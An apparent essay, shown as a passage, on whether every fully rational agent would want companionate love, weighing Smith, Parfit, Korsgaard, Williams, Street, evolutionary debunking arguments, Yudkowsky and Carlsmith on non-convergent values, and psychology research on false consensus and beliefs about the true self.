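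Smith supports the fourth step by pointing out that people argue about what to do as though there were an answer to find, and that argument has produced agreement on some questions, such as slavery. He accepts that if rational people did not converge, there would be no reasons of the kind he describes.

Agreement about slavery is poor evidence that fully rational agents would agree about love. Opponents of slavery could show slave-owners that they had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, or that they were making exceptions they couldn't defend. But a person who feels no affection may have no false belief to correct.

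Even if all fully rational people agreed about reasons, Wentworth might still be free to refuse to press the button. Smith discusses two people, one who likes wine and one who likes beer. They needn't disagree about reasons, because tastes can be part of a person's circumstances, and both can accept that someone who likes wine has a reason to go to a wine bar. If the capacity for love is a similar circumstance, every fully rational person could agree that a loving father should live near his children and that Wentworth should not press the button.

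### Helping without warmth

In later papers, including *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015), Smith tries to show what some of the shared desires would be. He starts from the idea that an agent is something that finds out about the world and acts to satisfy its desires. An ideal agent would be as good as possible at both.

The two abilities can conflict. A man who badly wants his business to be sound may talk himself into believing that it is. Smith therefore thinks an ideal agent must want its desires not to interfere with its search for the truth. Thinking and acting also take time, so the agent relies on its later self to have these abilities and use them. It must want to help that later self and not interfere with it. Smith argues that the later self has no special status, so the agent must want the same for everyone. Whatever else ideal agents wanted, they would all want to help others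 have these abilities and not to interfere with how others use them.

The step from caring about one's later self to caring about everyone is the hardest to accept. A woman writing a book relies on her later self to finish it, but not on a stranger in Peru. She seems able to care about her later self without caring about the stranger, and it isn't obvious how that would be inconsistent.

Even if the step is sound, the dutiful son already does what it requires. He makes sure his mother has her glasses and her hearing aid, and he doesn't overrule her about her own money. If he wants these things for her, he has the desire Smith describes, and he can have it without feeling any warmth. That desire also extends to everybody, whereas we feel companionate love for only a few people. Smith allows ideal agents to have other desires, as long as the shared ones take priority. Love could be one of these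 optional desires, like an interest in sailing.

### Agreeing that love is good

Derek Parfit's claim was about beliefs rather than desires. In *On What Matters* (2011), he held that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and weren't under any distorting influence. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to believe that there are truths about what matters.

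Parfit's most convincing cases concern pain. Almost everyone who has been in agony believes they have a reason to avoid more of it, whatever else they want. Love is a harder case, partly because it's unclear what would count as a distorting influence. A mother can say that ambition distorts Wentworth's judgment, and he can reply that affection distorts hers, since she has loved her children for years and could hardly bear to conclude that such love was optional. Unless we can identify the distortion without first deciding who is right, we can't use Parfit's conditions to work out what they would agree on.

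They might also agree that love is good and still live differently. Wentworth could believe he has some reason to want love without wanting it, just as a smoker can believe she has a reason to quit without wanting to. Parfit would say that Wentworth was failing to respond to a reason. But both of them might conclude that love and research are each worth building a life around. If so, Wentworth would be no more mistaken than a doctor who accepts that teaching is valuable but doesn't want to teach.

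### Valuing one's own humanity

Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins with what people do whenever they act for a reason:

1. We can step back from our desires, so we need a reason before we act on one.
2. Our reasons come from descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as teacher, friend or mother. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
3. We could give up any one of them, but we need some identity or other, because otherwise we would have no reason to do anything.
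4. We have this need because we are human, which for Korsgaard means that we are creatures who act on reasons. So anyone who takes a practical identity seriously must value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. So anyone who values their own humanity must value other people's too.

The last two steps are open to doubt. A singer needs her lungs, but she doesn't have to value being a creature with lungs for its own sake. People can also understand a reason without sharing it, as an Everton fan understands why a Liverpool fan wants Liverpool to win.

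If the argument works, it does require Wentworth not to treat other people as mere tools or obstacles. But a person could give up identities such as friend and mother, or never take them on. A researcher can value her humanity through her research.

Immanuel Kant, whose ethics Korsgaard develops, didn't think that a rational person had to feel affection. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that duty can't command love as a feeling, though it can command us to do good to others, which he called practical love. He imagined a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who helps them because it is his duty. Kant thought this man could give himself a higher worth than a good-natured temperament could, a ranking many people find unattractive.

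### Starting from what a person already cares about

Like Smith, Bernard Williams thought that reasons depend on what a person would want after deliberating well, but he denied that everyone who deliberated well would want the same things. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to a motive for it from their existing motives, which include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol he has mistaken for gin. Imagination can also help, as when someone pictures a quiet retirement in detail and realises she would hate it.

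Williams takes one example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because the men of the family have always been soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family is wrong, unless joining would serve something Owen already cares about. Readers who tell Wentworth that he has a reason to love, whether or not he cares about it, are making a similar claim to the family's.

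This view still lets us criticize people in many ways. In a later paper, Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly and, when reminded that she is his wife, replies that he doesn't care. Williams would call him selfish or brutal and say that it would be better if he were nicer to her, but he doesn't think these criticisms show that the man has a reason to change.

By Williams's standard, Wentworth may have a reason to love that he hasn't discovered. If imagining lasting affection well could lead him from his sympathy for people in pain to a wish for such affection, he already has a reason to press the button. Someone without that sympathy might have no reason to press it.

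### Consistent people with strange values

Williams's account raises the question of how strange a perfect reasoner's values could be. Sharon Street argues that there is hardly any limit. In a 2009 paper, she defends a character Parfit invented as an example of irrationality. The character cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation on a Tuesday than a much milder one on a Wednesday.

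Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics". Philosophers have invented several others, including John Rawls's man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and Allan Gibbard's version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Street thinks these people have made no mistake if their values are consistent and they have all the facts right.

This is hard to believe, perhaps because we give these characters ordinary human feelings without noticing it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Parfit's example. On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he then regrets scheduling the operation. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would in effect be in conflict, which may be why he seems irrational to us. If he still didn't mind the operation once Tuesday came, he would be even stranger,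 but he wouldn't have this conflict.

Wentworth is hardly eccentric by comparison. He wants to understand minds, go dancing and avoid bad relationships, and his plans are consistent from one day to the next. If the man who counts grass could be fully rational, it would be odd to deny that a person without companionate love could be too.

Believers in convergence can deny that the eccentrics are fully rational, because a rational person responds to the reasons there are, including the reason not to torture people. The two sides then partly disagree about what "rational" means. It is very unlikely that all rational agents would want love if "rational" means consistent and well informed. If it means responding correctly to every reason, all rational agents will want whatever everyone has reason to want, but that is true by definition, and believers in convergence still have to show that everyone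 has reason to want love.

Street calls her position Humean constructivism, after David Hume. It holds that things have value only from the standpoint of creatures who value something, and that valuing alone commits those creatures to very little, but Korsgaard thinks it commits them to morality. Maclure (2020) argues in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* that a version of Street's view is more plausible than either Korsgaard's kind of constructivism or moral realism, the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them.

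### Bees, lions and parents

Charles Darwin gave an early version of the argument that human values depend on human history. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he suggested that if people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought such creatures would still have a conscience, but would consider different acts right.

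Humans prize love partly because their children need help for many years. A baby can't feed itself or run from danger. Parents who felt attached to their children raised more of them, and those children tended to inherit the capacity for attachment. Bonds between partners may also have helped by keeping two adults near the child. Octopuses grow up without parents, so even very clever ones might be baffled by our feelings about our children.

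A similar process may happen within a single life. A reader commenting on Wentworth's *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* suggested that people work backwards from their immediate urges to the values they endorse. Someone who feels companionate love enjoys relationships and so comes to regard good ones as an important goal, while someone who doesn't feel it finds other things to endorse. If this is right, even a person's considered judgment that love matters may depend on having felt it.

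In 2006 Street used the evolutionary story to argue against value realists, who believe in truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For example, she suggested that if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, men might feel that killing other men's children was called for.

Davies (2015), summarizing Street's argument, explains that most realists today accept that evolution did much to shape what we value. They must then explain how this influence relates to the truths they believe in. If it doesn't, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to the right values. If our ancestors survived because they grasped the truth about value, realists need to explain how that helped. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt that their children mattered left more descendants, and would have done so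 whether or not the feeling was correct.

### Whether evolution discredits love

Natural selection also produced our eyes, and nobody thinks this is a reason to doubt that trees exist. An evolved faculty can be reliable, but it matters why it was useful. Good eyesight spread partly because there were real lions, and ancestors who saw them could escape. The fact that loved children were more likely to survive seems enough to explain parental love, whether or not children are worth loving.

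Some realists reply that the two facts are connected. David Enoch argued in 2010 that if survival is at least somewhat good, then by pushing our ancestors towards survival, evolution would also have pushed them towards roughly true beliefs. The reply is consistent, but it assumes we already know something about what is good. It also supports care more directly than warmth. If it is good that children survive, then feeding them is good, and a clever octopus could accept that without wanting to feel affection.

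Another objection is that bonds like ours evolved several times, which might suggest that love is more than an accident of human history. About nine in ten bird species live in pairs, compared with fewer than one in ten mammal species. But the taste for sweetness also evolved more than once, and that alone gives nobody a reason to want it. Bonds between parents probably recur because in many species one adult can't easily raise the young alone. We could therefore expect love, or something like it, in other creatures with helpless young, but this convergence wouldn't extend to minds that developed in some other way.

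The best objection is that a belief can have an accidental origin and a good justification. A girl may learn Pythagoras's theorom only because her family moved to a town with a good school, but that doesn't make the theorem less true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction in the theory of meaning largely because he had studied at Oxford, and would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. He found this troubling, but he didn't think it proved him wrong.

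So the evolutionary argument can't show that love lacks a value everyone should recognise, but it weakens one common reason for believing in such a value, which is that nearly everybody agrees about it. Agreement is good evidence when many people reach the same conclusion independently. The tens of thousands of people in the surveys of love didn't, because they all descend from parents who looked after their children. The girl can also check her theorem by working through a proof. Anyone who thinks reason requires love needs comparable support for that claim, which can't depend on already feeling love.

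### More than one place to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing values with beliefs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. When a belief is false, Yudkowsky says, reality "hits back" by making predictions fail. These failures push minds that start with different beliefs towards the same picture of the world. He sees no similar pressure on what a mind ultimately wants, so he expects "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning different sets of values that reflection would leave unchanged.

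An invented rule shows how this could happen with love. Let *x* be the weight a person gives to affection, from 0 to 1. Suppose each round of reflection replaces *x* with 2*x*/(1 + *x*), because thinking about the people they are fond of leads them to value those people more. Someone who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.18, then to 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64, and keeps getting closer to the fixpoint at 1. So does everyone else who starts above 0. But 0 is also a fixpoint, so a person who starts there stays there however long they reflect.

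If nearly all humans start with some affection, reflection would seem to lead everyone to love, and the few people at 0 would be easy to overlook. It would then matter a good deal whether Wentworth feels nothing or very little. At 0.01, he would pass the halfway mark after seven rounds. Real reflection may not follow a rule like this, and a different rule could reduce small amounts of affection to nothing.

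Carlsmith asks why Yudkowsky's point wouldn't also apply to differences between humans. People share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, but he calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis" that most of them would come to agree after reflection. He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines near San Francisco. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs.

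Love may be like this even among people who feel it. They agree that you should visit your wife in hospital, but they might disagree about whether a mother may save her own child instead of five strangers, or whether it would be better to love everyone equally if a drug made that possible. Love can also set people against each other when they agree completely. As Carlsmith notes, many human desires are partial, meaning that people want good things for themselves and those close to them. Two fathers who love their sons equally may each want the one remaining place at a school for his own son.

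The case for contingency is strongest for minds with no human history. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, the essay that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, holds that an AI without some "seed of care" for friendship wouldn't grow to care about it. Its example is an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake, and that tries every plausible recipe and then eats the best one forever. The AI knows that a human would be bored, but it doesn't regard itself as defective. One of Wentworth's readers thought that most of the discussions published alongside that chapter expanded on Wentworth's thesis.

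Language models are a less clear case. They learn from human writing, which is full of love, so they may have a seed of some kind. *Dialogue* discusses whether good is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that very different minds would find because the world makes it useful. One speaker argues that neither humans nor language models have found such a concept yet, and that people judge fairly well in situations close to ordinary life but very badly outside them.

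### What people value and what they learn is good

In his November 2025 essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth says he thinks a person's values are roughly the things that produce a feeling of "yumminess" or yearning when the person imagines them. His include a mathematical theory of how minds work internally, a great night of dancing, and some dishes at particular restaurants. He uses "goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value. For example, children learn from parents, teachers and films that it is good to share and bad to steal or pick one's nose.

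Love is a large part of both human values and Goodness, since many people yearn for it above all else and everyone hears in songs and sermons that it is good. This overlap could help explain why love seems like something everyone must value. Wentworth has heard these messages but doesn't feel the yearning, so by his account love belongs to Goodness but not to his values.

He thinks people should pursue what they actually value, but he doesn't advise them to ignore everything they learned. He warns that someone who follows only his momentary feelings may lose his friends' trust, his money or his freedom.

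Yearning may be a poor test of value, especially for companionate love. One commenter firmly values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of driving over with their groceries. Another points out that a relationship feels much yummier when it is new than ten years later, even though it may be worth far more by then. Companionate love mostly belongs to those later years. A happily married man might long more for a new restaurant than for breakfast with his wife, but he would be badly mistaken to conclude that the restaurant mattered more to him.

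Someone else objected that Wentworth's account gives no way to distinguish a heroin addict from a gay man in a hostile society, since both yearn for something other people say is bad. The addict who wishes he didn't want heroin may be right about what he wants to want, while the gay man who hates his own desires is probably wrong. Wentworth needs some distinction like this himself, because his case against the button depends on the claim that a craving for heroin would not be an improvement, however strong the yearning.

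Wei Dai, who later wrote *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* partly with Wentworth's essay in mind, put a harder case to him. Suppose a sadist gets a lot of pleasure from torturing animals, and everyone has taught him it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, torture is among his values and the prohibition is only Goodness, so it seems he should obey the prohibition only when that helps him torture more animals in the long run.

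Wentworth replied that the sadist might have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping friends who hate cruelty. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do a lot of it. He thought people object to this mainly because they want their own values to be the "One True Universal Good". Asked about a person who enjoys harming others, he said he would wish that person luck in fulfilling their values and also try to stop them.

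Many people will find this much harder to accept than his refusal of love. Torture has a victim, whereas a man who leaves the button alone may disappoint somebody but doesn't harm her in any comparable way. If Smith or Korsgaard is right, everyone has reason to help or respect others, and that kind of argument might be extended to protect animals. It would give the sadist a reason not to torture without giving Wentworth any reason to feel affection. So a person can consistently believe that everyone has reason to avoid cruelty and that love is rationally optional.

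More broadly, Dai thinks Wentworth is too confident. As an intern in cryptography, Dai quickly broke a random number generator that its inventor had trusted, and cryptographers learn from such experiences not to rely on their own untested designs. In philosophy nobody can refute a bad theory so decisively, because its defender can always accept the strange consequences. Dai thinks this is a reason for less confidence, particularly as many clever people hold views that can't all be true. He objects to relying on invented theories when a lot is at stake, not to inventing them.

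His own policy is to keep his options open and avoid anything that might turn out to be very bad until he has done more philosophy. For Wentworth, that might mean keeping the button but not pressing it yet, since he could press it later but might not be able to undo the effect.

### A convergent good that leaves love out

Some people who take convergence seriously still don't expect it to include love. The commenter who thought companionate love too specific to humans put the most weight on maximising pleasant experience, but was very unsure about the details, including how to compare two pleasures, whose pleasure should count, and whether an experience has to be real. Another open question was whether a universe full of one perfect experience, repeated endlessly, would be as good as a varied one. The commenter added that if variety matters, love might be included indirectly, as one experience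 among many, though no particular agent would have to feel it.

The same commenter also considered reducing suffering, satisfying preferences, and "something we haven't thought of yet". Another reader expected most intelligent beings to settle on one of a few moral outlooks, though the details of their lives would vary. On either view, much of morality could be universal without companionate love being universal too.

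Pleasure may also appeal only to certain kinds of minds. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that pain grew out of simple reflexes for pulling away from damage, and that pleasure and pain reflect the particular way our brains evolved. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player without being happy or sad. If a good has to appeal to every possible mind, pleasure fails for much the same reason that love does. If it only has to appeal to minds that can suffer and enjoy things, someone could ask why we shouldn't narrow the requirement a little further, to minds that can love.

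### Why love matters no less

Wentworth tells his readers that he isn't asking them to downgrade the importance of love to them, and nothing he says requires it. People sometimes take "not everyone has reason to want love" to mean that love doesn't really matter, but that follows only if universal values are the only ones worth caring about. Most people who love their families have never believed this, and they would have to give up much of what they care about to accept it.

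Love already depends heavily on chance. A man may have met his wife only because he missed a train. If he had caught it, he would probably have married someone else, and he knows this without loving her any less. Learning that he could also have been born without the capacity for love shows him another way his love depended on chance, but it doesn't change what his wife is like or what they have been through together.

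If fully rational agents would not all agree about love, some people would lose a comforting belief. A woman who believes that love is the deepest truth about the universe, and that every mind is on its way to discovering it, would have to give that belief up, though she would still have the people she loves.

If reflection doesn't lead every mind back to love, people who love may even have a reason to be more careful with it, because love that disappears may never return. Yudkowsky has this worry about the future as a whole, which he thinks might be worth almost nothing if it lost even one important human value. A couple who have grown distant can't count on careful thought to bring the affection back, and they may do better to book a week away together while they still want to.

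## Why so many people expect everyone to want love

Many people are more confident that everyone would want love than the arguments for convergence can justify. Few of them have read Smith or Korsgaard, so their confidence probably comes from somewhere else.

Wentworth thinks many people expect everyone to want love because they wish it were true. In *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?*, he writes that many people seem "really desperate" for a story in which "their most precious values are the True Convergent Goodness or some such". Many of them find love especially precious, so they are especially eager for a reason why even someone who had never felt it would want to. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he adds that some people think goodness simply is love, and that more of it would solve all the world's problems. Those people presumably hear a rejection of love as a rejection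 of goodness.

He offers no study to support this. It's plausible enough, since a woman who gave up a career for her family might take comfort in thinking that anyone would have valued what she chose. But psychologists have tested several other habits of mind that could produce the same expectation without desperation. Their experiments were about other things, so applying the results to someone who has never felt companionate love is a guess.

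### Guessing from oneself

People who make a choice tend to think it is more common than people who reject it think it is. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, showed this in four studies of Stanford students. In the first, 320 students each read one of four stories. In one story, a man outside a supermarket reveals that he has just filmed you praising the shop, and asks to use the film in an advertisement. Students who would have agreed thought 75.6% of their peers would too. Those who would have refused thought 57.3% would agree.

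In the last study, researchers gave 80 students a real choice about whether to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would do it, while those who refused estimated 33%.

The effect also appears for choices that matter little to people. When Ross and colleagues surveyed another 80 students, those who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students shared their taste, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% preferred brown. The differences were much smaller on the questions closest to love, and neither was statistically significant. Students who preferred being alone estimated that 36.0% of students did, while those who preferred company estimated 30.7%. Students who expected to marry by thirty estimated that 74.5% would, while the rest estimated 71.9%.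 Expecting to marry by thirty is a poor measure of how much someone treasures love, but these results give no sign that people project their dearest values onto others more than their taste in bread.

Ross and colleagues suggest several causes besides the wish to feel normal. People mostly meet others like themselves, and their own choices come to mind easily. People also fill in missing details differently, which fits the disagreement about the button well. One reader may picture breakfast with his wife, while Wentworth pictures friends worrying about how to support their girlfriends. Each then uses his own picture to decide what he would do and to predict what others would do. According to Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect*, explanations of this kind have more support than those based on motives. The effect is reliable across 115 hypothesis tests and persists after people receive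 accurate information about others.

The same bias may explain why some readers treated Wentworth's refusal as a symptom. Students who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Those who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Similarly, people who would press the button without hesitation may wonder what is wrong with someone who wouldn't.

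But the effect is only relative. Ross and colleagues point out that a man who launches a revolution knows that few of his peers would join him, though he finds his choice less odd than other people do. So we should expect people who feel love to give higher estimates than people who don't, but we can't use the effect to determine whose estimate is right. It may also apply to Wentworth, who says that people without love don't want it and bases this mainly on his own case.

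The students were also guessing about peers they knew little about, whereas Wentworth's readers know that he differs from them in the relevant respect. False consensus probably doesn't fully explain why they still expect him to want love.

### A good person underneath

Some readers accept that Wentworth doesn't want love now but believe that he wants it deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to believe something good lies deep inside everyone. They also found that people's own moral values influence what they think is there.

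*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. Participants imagined someone very different from themselves who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a neutral way, such as coming to prefer cats. They said whether the change came from the person's "true self", from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. Each participant read four changes of each kind and, on average, attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones to the true self.

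In the second study, participants rated how far a change in a stranger had come from something deep within that person, on a nine-point scale. Each group gave higher ratings to changes towards its own values. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes towards liberal values, such as becoming concerned about the environment, and 4.89 to changes towards conservative values, such as becoming religious. Conservatives gave an average of 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones.

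If people think about love in this way, they will expect a loveless man to want it deep down, because they think love is good. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) comes close to this idea. It reports that observers' moral judgments affect their beliefs about what another person values and whether that person is happy, and traces both effects to beliefs about the true self. A reader who thinks love is good might therefore conclude that Wentworth values it and isn't quite as content as he sounds.

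The habit doesn't seem to require a high opinion of humanity. De Freitas and colleagues report in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* (2017) that even people who dislike humanity tend to see the true self as good. They also report finding the belief in three cultures that put more weight on people's ties to one another. So a cynic might still expect Wentworth to want love deep down.

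However, when participants had to say where a change came from, the effect was weak in the stories closest to love. When an alcoholic changed, 65% of participants traced a good change to the true self and 35% traced a bad one to it. The figures were 72% and 63% for a parent, and 63% and 68% for a romantic partner, a slight reversal that wasn't significant. A story about a boss showed a clearer reversal, at 44% and 59%, so the weak results may have nothing to do with love. A separate rating of how true the person was being to themselves slightly favoured the better partner. The parent and partner stories also described how people treated their children and partners without mentioning warmth, and no participant had to say whether someone who had never felt love would want to feel it.

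Beliefs about the true self may also partly reflect what people learn to approve of. Someone commenting on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* thought that Wentworth overstates how much loving connection matters to the average person and understates how much people absorb from those they admire. The commenter's example was a twelve-year-old girl who loves crop tops because older teenagers wear them, but whose enthusiasm is still real. People might similarly learn from parents and films that any decent person wants love, and then expect it of everyone. Lee and Feldman found that participants saw more of the true self in good changes they thought fitted social norms, though the link was weak.

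### Losing part of who someone is

Love may also seem to belong to the core of a person in a way that a taste for jazz doesn't. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five experiments on which changes to a mind make somebody seem like a different person. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after an accident, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim afterwards. The average was 2.3 if the operation left his mind unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he lost either his memories of his life or his desires, and 4.8 if he lost his conscience.

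In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait and changed nothing else. They rated how much each pill would change the person, from 0% to 100%. This table gives some of the averages.

| What the pill removes | Change to the person |
|---|---|
| Ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
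| Enjoyment of sex | 52.4% |
| Enjoyment of rock music | 29.3% |
| Ability to recognise celebrities | 18.9% |

The traits nearest to companionate love scored high, though companionate love itself wasn't among those tested. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication of this work, from 2025. If people also count love as part of who someone is, they may think a man without it is missing part of himself, when he may simply be a different sort of person.

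Unlike the pills, though, the button would add something rather than take it away. If love affects a person's identity as much as empathy does, pressing the button might turn Wentworth into somebody else, which is a reason not to press it. Strohminger and Nichols mention earlier research in which people were reluctant to take drugs that would enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves, and empathy and kindness topped the list. Those participants hesitated even though they already had some empathy and kindness, which makes Wentworth's reluctance seem much less strange.

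To explain the expectation, we have to combine this research with the belief in a good true self. A warm man who turns cold seems to have lost his true self, and Scrooge seems to discover his when he gives Bob Cratchit a pay rise. People who think in both ways will see losing love as damage and gaining it as recovery, even in someone who never had it.

### Treating values as facts

Perhaps people think love is objectively good, so they assume that anyone who doesn't want it has overlooked something. In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley tested whether people treat moral claims as objective. They told participants that somebody disagreed with them about a statement, and asked whether one of the two must be mistaken or both could be right. Participants treated many moral statements more like statements of fact than like matters of taste, though they were more willing to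 say both people could be right about contested issues such as abortion.

In a 2011 study, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues varied who was disagreeing about moral cases, such as a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. Participants were fairly willing to say that at least one of two judges must be mistaken if both came from the participants' own culture. They were less willing if one judge came from an isolated tribe, and less willing still if one was an extraterrestrial whose species mainly wanted more pentagons in the universe.

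Many people may therefore be objectivists only about creatures fairly like themselves. If they think about love as they think about stabbing, they will expect Wentworth, but not the pentagon-makers, to want it. But they may not think of love as a moral matter at all. Most of us would say that a man who stabs a stranger is wrong, but we'd more naturally say that a man without love is missing out.

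### Answering a different question

The simplest explanation may be that people imagine losing love when they try to imagine never having had it. A happily married man, asked whether someone without love would want it, may picture his own wife and children and imagine feeling nothing for them. Naturally, he would want the feeling back.

This explanation doesn't require him to have a motive or a theory of the true self. It also fits the comparison to losing joy that one of Wentworth's readers made. But I don't know of an experiment that tests it directly for love.

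People might also be making a sensible guess. Nearly everyone they know wants love, so they expect the next person to want it too. Even assuming that a stranger likes what you like can be reasonable if you know nothing else about him, since you are one example of a human being.

Nearly everyone we know can feel love, so we can't learn much from them about whether people who lack that capacity would want it. Suppose that 990 people in every 1,000 feel companionate love and are glad of it, and the other 10 have never felt it. If none of those 10 wants the feeling, 99% of the population wants love. If all 10 want it, 100% does. Someone judging by their acquaintances would hardly notice the difference, but that difference is what the disagreement with Wentworth is about.

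### How a survey could separate the explanations

A survey could describe one of four characters to each participant and ask whether, after careful thought, that character would want to feel love. The character would be either a human or an intelligent alien, and would either have lost the capacity for love through an illness or never have had it. The table gives my rough predictions of how the answers would differ under each explanation.

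| Explanation | Lost love or never had it | Human or alien |
|---|---|---|
| People want their own values to be universal | About the same | About the same |
| People guess from themselves | Somewhat higher if lost | Much higher for humans |
| People believe in a good true self | About the same | Higher for humans, unless aliens seem good underneath too |
| Love seems part of who someone is | Higher if lost | Depends on whether love seems central to the alien |
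| People treat love's value as a fact | About the same | Higher for humans |
| People imagine losing their own love | About the same | Higher for humans |
| People generalise from those they know | Higher if lost | Much higher for humans |

If participants expected all four characters to want love, that would support Wentworth's explanation, because someone who needs love to be a universal good should want aliens to recognise it too. But a belief in a good true self might also lead participants to expect this. In *Reply to decision letter #372*, the published correspondence about Lee and Feldman's study, a reviewer remarks that people see the essences of all kinds of things as good, so they may see aliens' essences as good too.

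Several rows of the table are nearly identical, so the survey would need extra questions. Half the participants could first write a few sentences about an ordinary day in the life of a woman who had never loved anyone. If they were much less confident than the other half that she would want love, the other half had probably been imagining their own loss. The researchers could also ask everyone how much they treasure love, and whether a person who had never tasted sweetness would want to. If participants were just as confident about sweetness, it would be hard to argue that they are defending their most precious value. If those who treasured love most were the surest about love but no surer than anyone else about sweetness, Wentworth would have the evidence he lacks now.

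### What an explanation proves

Even if Wentworth is right that people believe in convergence because they want to, their belief could still be true. A mother may believe that her son is innocent because she can't bear the alternative, and he may be innocent. To find out, we would look at where he was on the night of the burglary.

Wentworth may have motives too. Someone who thinks he can't feel love has an obvious reason to hope it is overrated, and someone who is proud of his work may like the idea that love makes other people complacent. I have no idea whether either is true of him. But if we dismissed his readers' view because it comforts them, we would have to dismiss his, and anyone else's, whenever it comforted the person who held it.

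An explanation weakens the evidence an intuition provides if it shows that people would have the intuition whether or not it was true. The vampires are an extreme example, because they would praise their lives whether or not those lives were good, which makes their praise worthless as evidence. Usually the explanation only weakens the evidence. Suppose 90% of people would expect everyone to want love if everyone really would on reflection, and 80% would expect it even if that were false. Someone who learns that a person has this expectation should then raise the probability of the claim from, say, 50% to about 53%.

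The explanations differ in how much they would undermine the expectation that everyone wants love. The belief in a good true self would undermine it a lot, because participants saw their own politics in strangers they knew almost nothing about. They would presumably have done so whatever those strangers were like. If readers find a wish for love in Wentworth by the same process, we learn about their values and very little about his.

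The man who imagines losing his own love makes a different mistake. He probably would want the feeling back, but the question is whether any reflective agent would want to feel love. The person who generalises from acquaintances has a better basis for the expectation, since they would have noticed if most people hadn't wanted love. But their evidence comes only from people who already feel love.

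Objectivism is harder to assess. People may treat love's value as a fact only because they have absorbed a norm, in which case they would do so whether or not there was such a fact. But if they do so because they have seen that loving someone is worthwhile for anyone, their intuition is good evidence. We can't tell which is true without some view about whether love has that kind of value, so we can't settle the matter with this explanation alone. The evolutionary argument about values has a similar problem.

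Even a complete explanation of this expectation would only remove a reason for believing that everyone would want love. It wouldn't be a reason to believe the opposite. If your thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, you can't use it to tell how warm the room is, but the room might still be at 20 degrees. The son who wants to feel something for his mother because she would be glad of it still has that reason, whatever psychologists discover about why people expect others to want love.

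The test applies to Wentworth's intuition as well as his readers'. He would probably feel no pull towards love even if it were the best thing that could happen to him, so not feeling it is weak evidence that he would be right to refuse love. His claim that he would lose some of his ambition is different, because it is a prediction about what love does to people.
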